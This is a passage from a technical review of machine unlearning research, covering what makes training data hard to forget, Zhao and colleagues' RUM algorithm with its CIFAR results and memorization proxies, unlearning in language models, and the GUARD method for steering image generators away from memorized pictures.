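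*LoReUn* (2025) also seems to contradict Zhao's work. It reports that CIFAR-10 images on which the original model has a low error are harder to unlearn than those with a high error. Typical images usually have low errors, so Zhao's work would suggest the opposite. The conflict may arise partly because the papers define success differently, and partly because a model can also reach a low error on an image by memorizing it. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) adopts Zhao's ordering, using memorization scores to build forget sets of increasing difficulty.

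Near-duplicates show most clearly why the definition matters. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that when images or texts similar to the target stay in the training data, the target's influence survives most unlearning methods, and even retraining falls short of what people expect. *How Hard Can It Be?* (ICML 2026) measures difficulty by the similarity between forget and retain data, and treats forgetting one of several copies of an image as impossible. That is true only if forgetting means losing the image altogether, because a model retrained without that copy would still learn the image from the others.

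Theory gives mixed support to Zhao's two factors. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analyse training that raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, as NegGrad+ does. When the two sets pull the weights along similar directions, the updates largely cancel and the model barely changes. This fits Zhao's view that entanglement makes data harder to remove. But they also prove that, in a small network trained on a mixture of signal and noise, stronger memorization makes forgetting easier, because memorized noise links the examples less closely.

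This conclusion appears to contradict Zhao's, but Chang and Khanna count unlearning as successful when the model moves away from its old weights, regardless of where it ends up. A memorized example could be easy to remove by that measure and still require large, precise weight changes to reach the retrained model.

### Language models and the effect of training

In language models, researchers usually want to remove a fact rather than the effect of particular training examples, so it matters how often the fact appears in the training data. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing some of them ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn facts such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, accuracy on direct questions fell below 20% for both common and rare biographies.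 When the model completed a sentence from a biography instead, it kept about 20 percentage points more accuracy on the common ones.

They found the same tendency in OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data, using real facts such as capital cities. The common facts had appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. Larger GPT-2 models also kept more of the biographical information after they stopped answering questions about it, so testing only with questions could make unlearning look better than it is.

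These results concern a different kind of difficulty from Zhao's. A sentence that appears ten times has a very low memorization score under Feldman's definition, because removing one copy changes little. It is hard to remove only because the researchers want every trace of the fact gone.

The effect of entanglement is clearer in text. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people, then tried to remove some of those facts. When a passage contained both facts to forget and facts to keep, unlearning almost always failed, and the model lost both kinds of fact at similar rates. Removing whole passages worked better, as did training the model on passages that stated each fact in its own sentence. This is stronger evidence about the effect of mixing than Zhao's image experiment, because Wu and colleagues could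 change how the text combined the facts while keeping the facts the same.

They also found that training on three paraphrases of each fact to be forgotten made unlearning harder, while paraphrasing only the retained facts made it easier. Paraphrasing all the facts improved unlearning overall, perhaps because varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more orderly way. They tested only fine-tuning and do not know whether the effects hold for a model's initial training.

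Other papers try to predict difficulty from the trained model itself. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes small changes to a model's weights and measures how much the probability of a given sentence changes. If the probability barely changes, the sentence counts as hard to remove. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) derives a score from the parts of the model that produce an answer. It says this improves on earlier work, including Zhao's, because that work can identify difficulty only after unlearning. This is wrong about Zhao's paper, since researchers can calculate its entanglement and memorization scores before unlearning begins.

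How hard memorized data is to remove may depend as much on where a model stores it as on how much the model memorizes. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) argues that training tends to store memorized natural text in the same features that support a language model's general abilities, so removing the text risks damaging those abilities. The length of training can also matter. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) studies "grokking", in which a model's test accuracy suddenly improves long after it has learned its training data. On CIFAR-10, models that had reached this stage could forget chosen images with less harm to their performance on the rest.

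Unlearning is sometimes hard because training discarded information that unlearning later needs. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, consider methods that use only the trained model and the forget set, as plain NegGrad does. For example, a learner might store just one number, the smallest value with a positive label. Two datasets might both have 5 as their smallest positive value, with 6 next in one and 60 next in the other. The trained models are identical, but deleting the 5 should change the stored number to 6 for the first dataset and 60 for the second, and no method can determine which is correct without the retained data.

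Radić and colleagues prove that a model must store additional information about its training data to handle every such request. They call this memorization, but it is a different quantity from Feldman's score. For simple learners like this one, this information can be as large as the entire dataset. Most methods in Zhao's experiments avoid the problem because they can use the retain set.

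## The RUM algorithm, its cost and its limits

A real deletion request will usually mix ordinary images, which the model would classify correctly even without training on them, with unusual ones that it has memorized. No single method did best on both kinds in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM), which divides a forget set into groups of similar examples and unlearns the groups one after another, using a method suited to each.

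### How RUM works

RUM begins with refinement, which splits the forget set $S$ into groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$ so that each example belongs to exactly one group. Any property that affects difficulty could determine the groups, but Zhao and colleagues used the memorization score and three groups: low, medium and high. The user then chooses an unlearning method for each group and an order for the groups. At step $i$, the chosen method unlearns $S_i$ using a temporary retain set

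$$R_i = R \cup S_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup S_K.$$

Groups still waiting their turn stay in the retain set, so each step removes only its own group. Groups that RUM has already processed belong to neither set. (The formula in the paper passes the original model to every step, which would discard the work of earlier steps. Each step evidently has to start from the model that the previous one produced.)

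The CIFAR-10 version does nothing to the low group, so the original model goes straight to the second step. In that step, Fine-tune trains it on the retain set and the high group, but not the medium group. In the third step, SalUn relabels the high group.

Zhao and colleagues chose these methods based on their earlier results for each group. They call Fine-tune the best method for the medium group, but SCRUB scored higher on it, so a better combination may exist.

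### Results

The forget set in the main test contained the 1,000 least memorized training images, the 1,000 with memorization scores closest to 0.5, and the 1,000 most memorized. The team applied four unlearning methods to it in three ways: all at once, in sequence on three random groups of 1,000, and in sequence on the three memorization groups. The third way is refinement-only RUM, which uses the same method for every group. The random groups were a control to check whether smaller groups alone would help. The table gives the tug-of-war scores.

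| | CIFAR-10, one go | CIFAR-10, random groups | CIFAR-10, refinement only | CIFAR-100, one go | CIFAR-100, random groups | CIFAR-100, refinement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 | 0.734 | 0.589 | 0.784 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.604 | 0.883 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 0.613 | 0.921 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.614 |

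Refinement improved every method on both datasets. Using random groups instead lowered every score, though only slightly for SalUn, so the benefit comes from sorting the images by memorization. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model classified 64.2% of the forget set correctly. Fine-tune came closer to this with memorization groups (69.1%) than with random groups (88.4%).

The evidence for choosing a different method for each group is weaker. Full RUM had the best score on CIFAR-10, 0.965, but refinement-only Fine-tune scored 0.937 with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.052, so the difference could be chance. The membership inference attack gives better support. The share of forgotten images that it classed as unseen differed from the retrained model's share by 3.4 percentage points for full RUM and 9.9 for refinement-only Fine-tune. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was the best method for all three groups,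 so full RUM was the same as refinement-only NegGrad+, which raised the score from 0.861 to 0.921.

The 3,000 images in this test were also in the larger groups the team had first used to compare the methods, so the test doesn't show whether methods chosen using one set of images work on another.

### Why later steps help SalUn

SalUn tends to make the model forget easy images too thoroughly. Using it on the whole CIFAR-10 forget set at once cut accuracy on that set to 40.1%, compared with 64.2% for the retrained model. With refinement, accuracy ended at 62.9%. The first step still lowered accuracy on the low group too much, but the next two steps raised it again, probably because they keep training the model on the retain set, which contains many similar ordinary images. Leaving the low group alone avoids the initial drop, and using SalUn only on the other two groups beat using it on all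 three.

The order of the groups had little effect on tug-of-war scores but sometimes a large effect on attack results. When SalUn started with the high group instead of the low one on CIFAR-10, its tug-of-war score fell only from 0.887 to 0.881, but its gap from the retrained model on the attack grew from 3.1 to 22.1 percentage points. For Fine-tune on CIFAR-10 and NegGrad+ on CIFAR-100, starting with the high group was slightly better on both measures. Zhao and colleagues give no general rule for choosing an order.

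### The cost of measuring memorization

To estimate exact memorization scores, researchers train many models on different parts of the data and compare the models trained on an example with those trained without it. Zhao and Triantafillou (2024), in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, looked for faster substitutes. Their timings imply that computing exact scores takes about 940 times as long as retraining the model once on CIFAR-10, and about 3,300 times as long on CIFAR-100, so it is impractical as a way to avoid a single retraining run.

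The confidence proxy is the probability the model gives to the correct label, averaged over all passes through the training data. It is high for images the model learns early and reliably, and low for memorized images. Three of the alternatives are also averages over training: the highest probability given to any class (maximum confidence), how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes (entropy), and how often its answer is right (binary accuracy). Loss curvature measures how sharply the error responds to small changes in the image. Holdout retraining trains the finished model further on unseen data, then measures how much its outputs on each training image change.

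The table shows how closely each proxy's ranking of the images matches the ranking by memorization score, and how much computing time the proxy adds as a share of retraining time. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship.

| | Correlation, CIFAR-10 | Correlation, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.80 | −0.91 | 17% | 8% |
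| Maximum confidence | −0.76 | −0.87 | 20% | 9% |
| Entropy | −0.75 | −0.80 | 27% | 12% |
| Binary accuracy | −0.71 | −0.89 | 17% | 7% |
| Holdout retraining | 0.67 | 0.62 | 16% | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 0.70 | 197% | 243% |

Confidence matches memorization best, but a company has to record it during the original training. Holdout retraining is less accurate but needs only the finished model and some new data.

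Zhao and Triantafillou tested refinement-only RUM with three proxies (confidence, binary accuracy and holdout retraining), four unlearning methods and three datasets. Refinement raised the tug-of-war score in all 36 combinations. It also raised ToW-MIA, the version based on the membership inference attack, in 32 combinations, but lowered it in the other four. On CIFAR-100, for example, Fine-tune's ToW-MIA fell from 0.880 in one go to 0.857 with refinement using the confidence proxy, and SalUn's fell from 0.705 to 0.641 using binary accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, SalUn's fell from 0.648 to 0.602 using confidence. All four drops are small enough to be due to chance.

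One of the 36 improvements is uncertain because Zhao's two papers report it differently. For SalUn on CIFAR-10 with the confidence proxy, the workshop paper gives 0.737 in one go and 0.859 with refinement, and the main paper reverses them. The workshop version is more plausible because the attack result listed beside 0.737 is typical of SalUn in one go.

Refinement roughly doubles the running time. On CIFAR-100, the refined methods took between 774 and 853 seconds with the confidence proxy, compared with 6,255 for retraining. Including the time to compute the proxy, the total is still only about a fifth of retraining time. On CIFAR-10, refined NegGrad+ took 376 seconds and the proxy another 73, which together is longer than the 427 seconds retraining took. A company could reuse the proxy values for later requests, but refined NegGrad+ would still take 88% of retraining time, far above the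 NeurIPS competition's limit of roughly 20%.

### Would it work on a real request?

The test set was unusually favourable to RUM. It contained equal numbers of images with low, medium and high memorization, although the model has barely memorized most of its training data. Doing nothing would already score well on a typical request, so RUM would have less to improve. The three groups also came from separate parts of the memorization scale, so the test doesn't show where to divide a request whose scores run continuously from low to high.

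Zhao and colleagues tuned each method's settings at every step until its accuracy closely matched that of a retrained model. A company using RUM would not have a retrained model to compare with. Refined methods were also tuned three times, while methods run in one go were tuned once. This can't explain the whole gain, because methods run on random groups were also tuned three times and did worse. The scores show what RUM can achieve with good settings, but how to find those settings without a retrained model remains unsolved.

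Doing nothing to the low group is hard to reconcile with a deletion request. If somebody asks a company to remove an ordinary photograph, RUM may return exactly the same model. The company could reply that a retrained model would behave almost identically. The simple attack supports this, since it gives nearly the same result on both models, but a stronger attack might find a difference.

Duplicates create a more serious problem. Suppose the training data contains ten copies of a private photograph and its owner asks for them all to be deleted. Repeated examples have low memorization scores, so RUM would put all ten in the low group and leave the model unchanged, even though it could have memorized the photograph. Scores for single examples do not measure what a model would lose if several similar examples were removed together.

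Deleting some people's data may also affect the privacy of others who never requested deletion. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that removing the examples most exposed to a privacy attack can expose others that had seemed safe, which they called the "privacy onion effect." RUM focuses on the same highly exposed, highly memorized examples, and Zhao and colleagues leave its effect on the remaining data to future work.

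Zhao and Triantafillou made a model unlearn 3,000 images five times in a row, recomputing holdout retraining each time. On CIFAR-10, refinement initially raised NegGrad+'s score from 0.771 to 0.901, but by the fifth round the scores were 0.890 without refinement and 0.893 with it. On Tiny-ImageNet, refined NegGrad+ ended with a lower ToW-MIA than NegGrad+ applied in one go (0.576 against 0.672). They explain that each round removes many of the most memorized images, so the remaining ones differ less and sorting them helps less. Most companies would delete a much smaller share of their data than the third of CIFAR-10's training images removed here. The experiment also did not measure whether the retained images became easier to attack.

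### Later tests and a method for language models

The largest later test comes from Zhao's own group. In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) replaced the older convolutional networks with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Refinement-only RUM with Fine-tune, NegGrad+ and SalUn again improved on the plain methods. The confidence proxy also worked on vision transformers, with correlations between −0.79 and −0.90 for the two they checked. RUM's benefit is therefore less likely to depend on one type of network, but the models are still image classifiers and the main measures are still ToW and ToW-MIA.

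There is little independent evidence on RUM. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) compares its own method with RUM on CIFAR-10 and reports that its method achieves a similarly small gap on the membership inference attack in much less time. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) criticises RUM because memorization scores require heavy computation and because RUM does not account for how the model represents the parts of a single example. The confidence proxy largely addresses the first criticism.

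Zhao and colleagues hoped that others would adapt RUM to language models, for which two members of their team had already developed a similar idea. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) define memorization as the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage that the model predicts exactly from the preceding text. Computing this share requires only one model, unlike the score in RUM, but the share can be high for a common phrase that the model would have learned from other texts.

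They show that an average can hide failures. They ran NegGrad's gradient ascent on 32 passages until average memorization fell to 33%, the level for text the model had never seen. Five passages were still above 60%, and eight had fallen below 10%, low enough that an attacker might notice. Their alternative, Selective Gradient Ascent, applies gradient ascent only to passages whose memorization is above a chosen limit, and checks every passage again after each round. If none is above the limit but the average is still too high, it continues with the most memorized passages. Like RUM, it leaves little-memorized data alone, but it needs no retain set and can return to a passage whose memorization rises again.

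### Steering image generators away from memorized pictures

Zhao's latest paper, *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026), argues that unlearning is costly and that removed information often resurfaces. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues provide evidence of resurfacing in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made models unlearn atypical aeroplane images, which reduced accuracy on those images to about 50%, similar to a retrained model. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy rose to nearly 100% for several methods, while the retrained model stayed at about 50%. There was no such contrast for typical images. RUM might have the same weakness, since its later steps also train on the retain set, but Siddiqui and colleagues did not test it.

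Zhao and colleagues instead propose GUARD, which changes how a text-to-image model generates a picture without changing its weights. Such a model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, predicting the noise at each step. Normally, it takes the prediction made without the prompt and moves it towards the prediction made with the prompt. GUARD moves it towards a safer version of the prompted prediction and away from the original one. The safer version is made by giving less weight to the parts of the prompt that attract unusually strong attention and tend to trigger memorized pictures.

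On prompts that made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce near-copies of training images, GUARD reduced average similarity to those images from 0.875 to 0.079, compared with 0.113 for the best earlier method. When the model reproduced only an image's general template, an earlier method did better, with a similarity of 0.479 against GUARD's 0.517. GUARD leaves the memorized images in the weights, so anyone with access to the model can still retrieve them.
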